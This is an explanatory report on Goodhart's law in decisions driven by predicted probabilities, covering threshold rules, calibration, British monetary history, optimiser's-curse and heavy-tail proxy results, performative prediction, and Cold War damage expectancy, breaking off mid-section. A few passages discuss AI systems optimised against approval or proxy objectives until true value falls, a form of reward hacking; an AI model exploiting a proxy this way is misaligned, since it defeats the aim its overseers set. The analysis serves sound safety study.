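# When a Predicted Probability Becomes the Target: Goodhart's Law in Risk-Based Decisions

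## Deciding by a predicted probability, and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, about money and inflation, and other writers have since applied it to school tests, hospital waiting times and the training of AI systems. It also bears on a common kind of decision, in which someone estimates the probability of an event and follows a fixed rule to choose an action based on that estimate. For example, a bank lends if the predicted chance of default is low enough. A court keeps a defendant in custody if the predicted chance of a new offence is high enough. A war planner adds weapons until the predicted chance of destroying a target reaches a set figure.

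Each of these decisions has an aim, such as sound loans or less crime, and a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the aim. The proxy here is a predicted probability or a number built from one (a predicted-risk proxy). Using one is sensible because nobody can observe next year's defaults today. But people can raise or lower a probability, or select strongly for a good value of it, without furthering the aim, or even while setting it back.

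### From a probability to an action

Let p be the probability of some bad event, and suppose that a precaution against it exists. A person who takes the precaution when nothing was going to happen pays a needless cost, C_FP (FP for "false positive"). A person who does nothing when the event is on its way pays C_FN ("false negative"). If the two correct choices cost nothing, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP and the expected cost of waiting is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

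$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If an unnecessary precaution counts as a loss of 1 and a missed event as a loss of 9, the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. At a 15% chance of the event, the expected loss is 0.85 from acting and 1.35 from waiting, so acting is right even though the precaution is unnecessary 85 times in 100. Two people who accept the same forecast can both be right to act differently if they weigh the two errors differently.

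When places are scarce, people usually rank by predicted probability instead. A clinic with 100 places takes the 100 patients at highest risk, so the number of places sets the threshold, regardless of the costs. When choosing among several plans, people may take the one with the highest predicted probability of success. Thresholds, rankings and maxima are all probability-based decision rules, meaning that the predicted probability determines the action.

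The formula assumes that the precaution works. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) discusses an example from Kleinberg and colleagues where this assumption holds, the decision whether to carry an umbrella. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain but keeps its owner dry, so the owner needs only a forecast to decide. Most precautions are less effective. If acting prevents only a share e of the loss, the threshold becomes C_FP/(C_FP + e × C_FN). With the values of C_FP and C_FN above, the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 0.18 when e is one half. When e is zero, the threshold is 1, so no probability short of certainty could justify acting. The value of e depends on the precaution and can't be inferred from p.

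### What calibration does and does not guarantee

A forecast is calibrated if events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. For example, it rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain. The threshold rule needs this property because otherwise it compares the wrong number with the threshold. But a calibrated forecast may still not distinguish wet days from dry ones. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on one day in five can announce 20% every day and be perfectly calibrated, and a listener with a threshold of 10% will then always carry an umbrella.

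A forecast that tells cases apart can still lead to a bad decision. For example, a hypothetical town has 1,000 houses and enough sandbags for 100 of them.

| Street | Forecast chance of flooding | Houses | Houses that flood without sandbags | Share of those floods that sandbags stop | Houses saved per 100 protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Terrace | 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 80% | 24 |
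| Hill | 0.01 | 800 | 8 | 100% | 1 |

A council that ranks houses by risk puts its sandbags on the riverside, where the water mostly comes over the top of them, and saves six houses. Sandbags on the terrace would have saved 24. No test of the forecast could reveal this mistake, because the forecast is calibrated in every row.

### Four conditions

A probability-based decision rule serves its aim when four things hold:

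1. The probability stays accurate for the cases the rule selects.
2. Nobody can move the score without moving the outcome.
3. High risk means that acting helps.
4. The predicted event and the costs cover everything the aim includes.

This report tests every case that follows against these. An invented example from Wang and colleagues has problems with most of them. The fictional state of West Dakota drops its age limit for driving licences and instead licenses teenagers by their predicted probability of an accident. Its training data contain nobody under 16, so the probabilities are unreliable for the younger drivers the policy newly allows. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to lower their children's predicted risk, but the move doesn't make the children better drivers. Because accidents are rare, the developers trained the model to predict speeding violations instead.

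Real systems have had the same problems. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American courts use to decide whether to detain people before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the training data, so the tool's thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, takes some of its inputs from a questionnaire in which defendants say, among other things, whether they agree that some people need rough treatment to send them a message. A defendant who sees the point of the question can answer no without being any less dangerous.

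The most disputed of the four is whether high risk means that acting helps. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems are like the umbrella, where the best action is obvious once the prediction is right. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no policy problem like this in their own analysis. One of their examples is a student with a high predicted risk of dropping out who is about to move to another city, so extra tutoring will not keep the student enrolled. The action can also change the risk. Setting a higher bail because a defendant looks likely to reoffend can itself make a new offence more likely. Researchers call a prediction performative when its use changes what it predicts. The sandbag arithmetic supports Wang and colleagues on the principle, but how often the gap is wide enough to matter is an empirical question, and the answer varies by field.

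A failure of the last condition is the hardest to notice. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts how Mullainathan and Obermeyer searched medical records for the factors that best predict a stroke, and found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies among them. None of these makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records showed who had seen a doctor, had the tests and received a billing code for stroke, and the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care. Its probabilities could still have been perfectly calibrated for the billing code, so a calibration check against those records would not have revealed the problem.

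Wang and colleagues checked eight consequential systems for seven shortcomings, which overlap with these four conditions, and found some evidence of every shortcoming in every system. They mark much of this evidence as partial or circumstantial, and some of it is their own reasoning about systems whose makers publish little. So the survey is better evidence that these failures are possible almost everywhere than that they have caused harm everywhere.

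### Goodhart's sentence

Most people associate Goodhart's law with the second condition, about moving a score without moving the outcome, but Goodhart was addressing a rather different problem, British monetary policy. He was then an adviser at the Bank of England, and he spoke on the subject at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first to refer to the law. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

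This regularity linked the quantity of money to national income, and so to inflation. Central banks could not set inflation directly, so they looked for a monetary aggregate (a total of some kinds of money in the economy) that had moved steadily with incomes in the past, and tried to use it to guide policy. In an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that in most countries the breakdown was worst for the aggregate the central bank had chosen.

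In Britain the mechanism is fairly clear. Until 1971 the Bank of England capped bank lending, and the big clearing banks ran a cartel that pegged the rates they charged borrowers and paid depositors. A reform that year ended both. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) traces the rapid money growth that followed to the gap between the two rates. The Bank's equations for M3, a broad measure of money that includes most bank deposits, left out the gap because it had never varied under the cartel, so its effect could not be estimated from past data. Once the banks began to compete, the gap narrowed and at times turned negative, which meant a company could profit by borrowing money and depositing it. Over six months of 1973 M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30%, far more than past experience implied, and Goodhart judged that much of the growth was artificial and meant little for the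 real economy. The Bank made the problem worse by requiring banks to lodge special deposits with it, a method of control that narrowed the gap further.

M1, a narrower measure made up mainly of cash and current accounts, stayed close to what the old equations implied. Goodhart had argued inside the Bank in early 1971 for giving it more weight, but the Bank did not do so. M1 left out most of the interest-bearing deposits that the banks were now competing for, which may be enough to explain its stability. Its stability therefore does not by itself show that a measure stays reliable when it isn't used to guide policy.

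A formal monetary target can hardly have caused the British breakdown of 1972 and 1973, although accounts of Goodhart's law often mention such targets. *The long road to 1981*, a history of British money supply targets, reports that the authorities seemed to care little about any form of monetary control before 1974 and began to take targets seriously only from 1975. The breakdown was in an equation that officials had relied on when they changed the rules, and it happened because the change removed a condition the equation depended on.

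In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart describes the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's worked-out argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under the next. Goodhart also points out that authorities want to show they have met the targets they set, so they may change their own conduct, or ignore others' manipulation of the figures, to claim success. Popular versions of the law tend to leave this out.

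### Strathern's and Campbell's versions

Later versions of the law were worded more absolutely. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes a form from Goodhart's 1984 book in which the regularity "will collapse", rather than tends to collapse. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) told readers in the City of London that a statistic which gives true readings when used for observation gives false ones when used for control. The version that most people now know came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) dealt with the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

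Strathern's sentence is much broader than Goodhart's. He described a relationship between a quantity that officials could influence and one that they cared about, and what happens to that relationship when they rely on it. Strathern's sentence applies to any measure that anyone makes a target. Taken literally, it is too strong. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, gives the example of a thermostat, which measures and targets a room's temperature without making temperature a worse measure of warmth. Another of his examples is the campaign against smallpox, for which the number of infections was both the target and a very good measure of success. In both cases the measure is the aim, or very close to it, so there is no relationship between two separate quantities to break down. Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist who studies proxies, makes a more defensible claim in the University of Bonn's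 *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). He says that using a proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from its goal, but does not necessarily make it useless.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related law independently. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a version of which he presented in 1974, Campbell (1976) held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. Both effects appeared in English hospitals in the 2000s, when emergency departments had targets for waiting times. Thomas and Uminsky cite research by Bevan and Hood in which official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been. Some hospitals also cancelled scheduled operations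 to free staff for the emergency room, or kept patients queuing in ambulances.

### Why predicted probabilities are a special case

Goodhart's narrower wording fits predicted probabilities better than Strathern's does. A risk score summarises observed regularities, such as how often people with certain features have defaulted or reoffended. A decision rule then puts pressure on those regularities for purposes of control. Thomas and Uminsky note that later writers have divided the resulting failures into four kinds. Davies's remedy is to target the thing you care about instead of something you believe goes with it. That is mostly impossible here, because the outcome, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, is still in the future when the decision is made.

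Probabilities also look more neutral than they are, because a number such as 0.37 doesn't show the choices involved in producing and using it. Someone has chosen which event to predict and which records to learn from, and the threshold reflects a view about how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime. Wang and colleagues observe that decision rules based on probabilities seem to take the politics out of policy because they seem to reflect objective patterns in the world, whereas a policymaker's judgement would invite challenge as subjective.

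Developers usually measure accuracy on past cases, before anyone has acted on the score. In 2017 Epic, one of the largest American health technology companies, released a tool for predicting sepsis and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. (The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who does not; random guessing gets 0.5.) Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study, which Wang and colleagues cite, found an AUC of 0.63. The earlier figure was a poor guide to performance in the wards, though the study does not prove that using the tool caused the drop.

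Checking a forecast afterwards is even harder, because acting on it removes some of the evidence of whether it was right. If a court detains a man because his score is high and he commits no crime, the record is the same whether detention prevented a crime or he would not have committed one anyway.

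## How optimising a good predictor can defeat its purpose

Goodhart's sentence describes a breakdown but doesn't explain how it happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who can't observe the aim directly and so allows only options whose proxy value reaches a threshold. The table lists each mechanism with an invented example about a predicted risk.

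| Kind of failure | Why the proxy and the aim part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a good proxy value also selects for lucky errors | A buyer picks the supplier with the lowest estimated failure rate, which partly reflects a lucky year |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship | In patients with a systolic blood pressure of 110 to 180, lower pressure means a lower risk of stroke, so a patient at 60, who is in shock, gets the best score |
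| Causal | The decision-maker's own action breaks the link | People who take vitamins look after themselves and die less often, so a clinic that hands out vitamins lowers its patients' predicted risk but not their real one |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the rule | A haulage firm learns that safety inspectors go by reported driving hours, and reports fewer |

Regressional and extremal failures can arise just from choosing among options, without changing any of them. An extremal failure can happen because the model was too simple, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve, or because the world really works differently at the extremes.

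A causal failure can happen even when the model is correct. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator uses a good model of wind speeds to place windmills, but builds so many in one area that they change the wind. The collapse of the Bank of England's M3 equation was mostly a causal failure, since the Bank's own reform ended the cartel on which the equation depended. Several of the mechanisms often operate together. Manheim and Garrabrant call only the regressional kind unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the aim at the extremes.

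### The lowest of a hundred estimates

Suppose a company must choose one of 100 suppliers, and each has the same 5% chance of failing to deliver. The company doesn't know this. It has an estimate for each supplier that is right on average but has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 3% and 7%. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the lowest of 100 estimates lies on average about 2.51 standard errors below the mean:

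$$5\% - 2.51 \times 2\% \approx 0\%.$$

The supplier with the lowest estimate therefore looks riskless, but its true risk is 5%, the same as everyone else's. Much the same happens when the estimates come from counting past failures. An estimate based on 120 past orders has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and a supplier with a 5% failure rate will fail on six of those orders on average. Yet in about four out of five searches among 100 such suppliers, the best record shows one failure or none.

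Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online encyclopedia entry, compares it with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The curse gets worse as the number of options grows. With ten suppliers, the lowest estimate would average about 1.9%.

Because this company's suppliers are all equally risky, the harm comes from believing the estimate rather than from choosing the wrong supplier. Suppose the company keeps no backup stock when a supplier's estimated risk is below 1%. If it searches through 100 suppliers, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will have an estimate below 1%, even though none has a true risk that low.

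These estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for any one supplier average out to zero, but they are not calibrated. Of the suppliers with an estimate near 0%, 5% will fail. A calibration check could reveal this with enough past forecasts, but only about 2.3% of the estimates fall below 1%. In 1,000 past forecasts, about 23 suppliers would have estimates that low, and there is a 30% chance that none of them failed.

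Such a search especially favours options that nobody knows much about. In Arbital's example, five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five would each lose $20, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten.

The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, and to pull harder when the estimate is noisy. If the suppliers' true risks varied around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point, an estimate of 0% with a standard error of 2 points should become

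$$5\% + \frac{1^2}{1^2+2^2}\,(0\% - 5\%) = 4\%.$$

This works if the decision-maker knows how much the true risks vary and how large the errors are. Arbital warns that a search over a very wide range of options tends to select the ones for which these assumptions are wrong.

### Why the tail of the error matters

The suppliers differed only in the random errors in their estimates. Usually the options differ in quality too, and then selecting on a noisy proxy helps somewhat. How much it helps, and whether it can become harmful, depends mainly on how common very large errors are.

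El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy M as the aim G plus a discrepancy ξ:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

For a predicted risk, G could be how safe an option is and M how safe it looks. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume at first that the error ξ = M − G is independent of G, and write ε for the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G. The correlation between M and G over all options is then ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²). They then ask how strongly M and G correlate within the top share α of options, ranked by M.

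In the weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero, so selecting harder does not help. In the strong form, it becomes negative, and selecting harder lowers the value of the aim. In the infinite form, the average value of the aim falls without limit.

Which of the two happens depends on the tail of the error distribution, because the tail determines how rare very large errors are. Under a normal curve, fewer than 1% of the errors that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five, so an option with an extremely high proxy value probably has a high value of the aim as well. Under a heavy tail in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks like 1/x³, about half of the errors that exceed four units also exceed five, so extra selection mostly finds larger errors.

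El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several combinations:

| Distribution of the aim | Distribution of the discrepancy | What happens as selection gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The aim keeps improving, while the correlation falls towards zero very slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The aim improves and then levels off (weak form) |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | The aim improves, then falls back to its average without selection (strong form) |
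| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the aim's | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail than the aim's | The correlation becomes negative (strong form) |

A negative correlation is surprising when the error is independent of the aim. It arises because, under a power law, errors that pass a higher threshold tend to pass it by more. Suppose the aim lies between 0 and 1, only options with a proxy value of at least 10 survive, and the density of the errors falls like 1/x⁵. An option whose aim is 1 needs an error of at least 9 to survive, and these survivors have an average proxy value of 13. An option whose aim is 0 needs an error of at least 10, and these survivors average 13.3, so the worse options that survive have higher scores on average.

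El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the heavy-tailed case that selecting too small a share can be counterproductive. The limit depends on the correlation between proxy and aim. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest safe share is roughly the top 49%. With 0.99 it is about 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures are alarming, since few risk scores correlate at 0.9 with anything that matters, but they assume that the discrepancy is independent of the aim and has a heavy tail. The underlying theorem also requires ε to be very small, and the rule drops a constant that depends on the tail, so 49% is only a rough guide. If both quantities are normal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's corresponding limit is exp(−1/(2ε²)), which gives about 12% for a correlation of 0.9 and about two in 100 billion for 0.99. In that case, the aim still improves even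 beyond the limit. In one of their examples where both quantities have heavy tails, the harm begins only when someone selects about one option in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system that learns a user's taste from feedback. The proxy is the user's predicted satisfaction, which is accurate except that it underestimates how far past recommendations shift what the user wants. Across 100,000 versions of the system, predicted and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction scored 61,099 on that measure but 986 on true satisfaction, while the best available version scored 56,539 on both. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this as strong evidence about real systems, but it does show that when a single assumption is wrong, the proxy can stay highly correlated with the true goal and the option that scores highest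 on it can still be a very poor choice.

A predicted probability can be wrong by at most 1, so its error has no heavy tail if the aim is only to make an event less frequent. Heavy tails arise when the aim depends on how much is at stake. If an engineer understates the probability of failure by one percentage point, the estimate of expected deaths is too low by 1 for a bus with 100 passengers and by 1,000 for a dam above a town of 100,000 people.

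### When the error depends on the aim

The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes a short argument that, if the proxy's error is independent of the aim, selecting on the proxy is never worse on average than choosing at random. An option with a higher value of the aim needs less help from error to pass any given threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse option. Under independence, then, selecting too hard can erase all the gains from milder selection, as in the strong form of the law, but it can't push the average below that of a random choice.

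If the error depends on the aim, this protection disappears. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where worse options have errors with thicker tails. The error has the same variance and averages zero whatever the value of the aim, so checking its mean and variance would not reveal the problem. But as selection for high proxy values gets stricter, more of the selected options are very bad ones with very large errors, and the average value of the aim among them falls without limit.

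Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence in two settings. In one, aim and discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When someone selects for proxy values above a high threshold m, the average value of the aim among the selected options is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m.$$

If a is 4 and b is 1, raising the threshold by one unit raises the aim by 0.8 units when the two are independent, by about 0.71 when their covariance is 1, and by 1 when it is −1. The correlation between the proxy and the aim among the selected options still goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign because the aim keeps rising even as the proxy becomes less informative.

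The result requires the aim to vary more than the discrepancy, because otherwise raising the threshold can lower the expected aim. For example, if the aim has variance 1, the discrepancy has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the expected aim falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit the threshold rises. A normally distributed discrepancy is therefore safe at any level of selection if it is independent of the aim, but not if it is large and has a strong negative correlation with the aim.

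In the other setting, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, and large discrepancies go with low values of the aim. Selection then drives the aim to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. When the tail parameter b (here the shape of the tail, not a variance) is 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average aim to a quarter. When b is 5, which gives a lighter tail, it cuts the average to a sixteenth. Majka and El-Mhamdi present this as an example, not a general law, but it shows that a lighter tail is not always safer.

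### What happens to everything the proxy leaves out

So far the proxy has been a noisy measure of the whole aim, but a proxy can also measure just part of the aim exactly. A city that wants only to minimise the predicted probability of an accident at a junction can lower the speed limit, then ban lorries, then close the junction. Even if the prediction is right at every step, these measures lengthen journeys, and the proxy does not include travel time.

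Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe the state of the world by a list of features, such as safety and speed, and assume that people want more of each. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses more of them. The proxy covers only some of the features. If optimisation settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value in that state.

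An optimiser that has maximised the proxy must have pushed every feature the proxy omits to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy further.

Their illustration is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. No feature can go below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. If the designers optimise only for revenue and engagement, those two end up at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

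A feature falling to its minimum may do little harm if that feature doesn't matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore identify two conditions that together guarantee that optimising the proxy will eventually push true value below any given level. The first is compactness, which roughly means that nobody can keep changing the world in any direction without either exceeding the resources or dropping below any given level of true value. The second is that at least one feature missing from the proxy can fall low enough to cause such a loss.

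In the model from *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a world that isn't using all its resources can improve in every feature at once. Once the resources are used up, every gain must come at the expense of something else. A comment under the piece therefore overstates its objection that the model leaves no room for pure gains in efficiency, such as sleeping in one's bed instead of on the floor. Still, the real world may offer more of these gains than the model allows.

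### Neth's objections and his replacement

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the theorem about missing features but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His main example has two features, x and y, which could stand for happiness and beauty. Neither can be negative, true value is x + y, and resources limit them so that

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best possible state has x = y ≈ 3.32, with a true value of about 6.64. Suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone, and that the world starts at (3, 3). The model doesn't fix the route an optimiser takes, but one that first uses up the spare resources and then starts trading y for x would go through these states:

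| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises in every row, but true value rises at first and then falls well below its starting point. Neth notes that other researchers have found similar curves in AI systems trained against a model that predicts human approval.

If the same optimisation starts from (2, 2), where true value is 4, it ends in the same place, at 4.25, and the world is slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the starting point, so it is too weak to explain why one optimisation does harm and the other doesn't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a collapse that happens only if some missing feature can fall far enough, and here y can't fall below zero.

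Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. Neth uses an S-shaped function to map x + y to a value between 0 and 1. This preserves the order of all the states, so optimising the proxy still leads to the same bad corner, but compactness no longer holds. Proxy optimisation can therefore go wrong even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

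Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state where true value is highest, at least one missing feature is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then can't lead to the best state. Actual Balance holds if some missing feature is above its minimum in the current state, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. Optimising the proxy then makes things worse than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for any starting state. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but fails at (2, 2).

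Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the theorem already establishes that the missing features end up at their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that such a state is worse than today's. Its advantage is that people can argue about it in a particular case. For example, a city's residents can answer whether a city with no accidents and no traffic would be worse than the present one.

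The result also covers probabilities. Neth points out that the features can be expected values, and a probability is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem about missing features applies even if the proxy only correlates with true value and isn't part of it, as with many risk scores. But the theorem describes where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there, so a slow optimiser may do good for a long time.

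Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. An optimiser can hold constant every feature missing from the proxy, or people can keep replacing the proxy so that it includes the features that matter most at the time. Neth replies that both remedies require people to measure or control features they left out because they couldn't measure them. He suggests stopping when things get worse and looking for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, though he concedes that the damage may be delayed or have other causes.

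### Predictions that change what they predict

In all these models, the relation between an option and its outcome stays fixed while someone searches among the options. Performative predictions, such as a risk score that leads a court to set higher bail, change that relation.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this into mathematical form. Let θ be the settings of a predictive model, Z a case (a person's features together with the outcome), and ℓ(Z; θ) the loss, a penalty for predicting that case badly. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model and write D(θ) for the cases that arise once people act on its predictions. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on those cases:

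$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it itself produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

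An optimal model performs best when each candidate is tested on the data that would result from using that candidate, whereas a stable model fits the data resulting from its own use at least as well as any other model would. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) extends both definitions to a broad class of predictors that output probabilities. It describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality nobody can refute from the data it induces.

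Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For one kind of coin, the chance of heads is 0.5 + μ + εθ and the forecast is 0.5 + θ, where ε is now the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable model forecasts a chance of heads of about 0.722, and the optimal model forecasts 0.75.

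| Model | θ | Forecast chance of heads | Actual share of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before anyone used the forecasts | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

Only the stable model is calibrated. The optimal model gives exaggerated probabilities, which improve its accuracy because they make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy alone therefore also rewards influence over the outcome.

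This is harmless with a coin, but it may not be with patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses models that predict whether a patient will die. A high prediction can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which then causes the death. Suppose that 40% of a group of patients die with treatment and 90% die without it, and that doctors withdraw treatment when the predicted risk is above 80%. A model that predicts 40% for these patients and one that predicts 90% are both stable and perfectly calibrated, because each prediction leads to the death rate it predicts. The average squared error is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The second model is therefore "performatively optimal" because its predictions are more accurate, even though more patients die when doctors use it.

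A prediction can also make itself wrong by changing what people do. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and later looks wrong because the measures worked. In an extreme case, people always prevent an event that a model rates as likely and always ignore one that it rates as unlikely. Each new round of data then contradicts the last forecast, so no stable model exists.

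Most organisations respond to such shifts by retraining the model on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the coin example, θ converges in only a few rounds, going from 0.2 to 0.22 to 0.222. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. The doctors' threshold breaks these conditions, because raising the prediction from 79% to 81% causes a large jump in deaths.

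Their framework also includes people who change their features to get a better score, which Manheim and Garrabrant list as the adversarial failure. Retraining can then make the predictions accurate again, but people will still have wasted effort on looking safer.

### When optimising a proxy is harmless

Some proxies are highest in the same state as the true value. Neth gives an example in which x + y can't exceed 5, neither feature can be negative, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Optimising the proxy drives x to zero, as the theorem requires, but the best state also has x = 0, so no true value is lost. Leaving a feature out of the proxy also does no harm if the optimiser can't affect that feature. In the umbrella decision, neither the forecast nor the choice affects the rain, so the stable, optimal and ordinary models are all the same.

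*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that if a proxy measures the whole aim with some noise, it is safe to optimise it as hard as possible when the errors are independent of the aim and have light tails. The chosen option is still expected to be the best one, but it will be less good than its score suggests, so the score needs correcting before anyone compares it with a threshold.

Mild optimisation is often harmless even when hard optimisation isn't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a proxy made up of the features that currently matter most improves true value near the starting point, provided the optimiser doesn't waste resources. This is a reason to stop optimising early, or to choose at random among the better options instead of taking the very best (a method called quantilization).

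Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance how far a predictor can be optimised before it defeats its purpose, and that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation. The first claim is well supported, because a correlation of 0.9 is not enough to tell whether a predictor's errors permit hard selection. The second is weaker, because it is inferred from how narrow the safe conditions are and not from measurements of real errors. Such measurements are hard to get because the relevant errors are rare. A thousand past cases contain about one error from the most extreme 0.1%, while picking the best of a million options depends on errors a thousand times rarer.

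## Nuclear war planning: the probability of destroying each target

During the Cold War, American planners assigned nuclear weapons to a target until the predicted probability of destroying it, called the damage expectancy, reached a required level, usually 90%. They applied this rule, which looks prudent for a single target, to a long list of targets. According to *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), the first integrated American war plan, at full strength, would have delivered more than 3,200 weapons to 1,060 targets. President Eisenhower told an aide that the plan frightened the devil out of him.

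### How damage expectancy works

Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), once top secret, defines damage expectancy as the probability of achieving a given degree of damage, considering all operational factors and weapons effects. In its simplest form it is a product of four probabilities:

$$DE = P_{\text{survives}} \times P_{\text{works}} \times P_{\text{arrives}} \times P_{\text{damages}}.$$

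To destroy its target, the weapon must survive any enemy attack before launch, work as designed, get through the defences, and then do the required damage. If the probabilities of these steps were 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.78 (invented values), the probability of destroying the target would be their product, 0.60.

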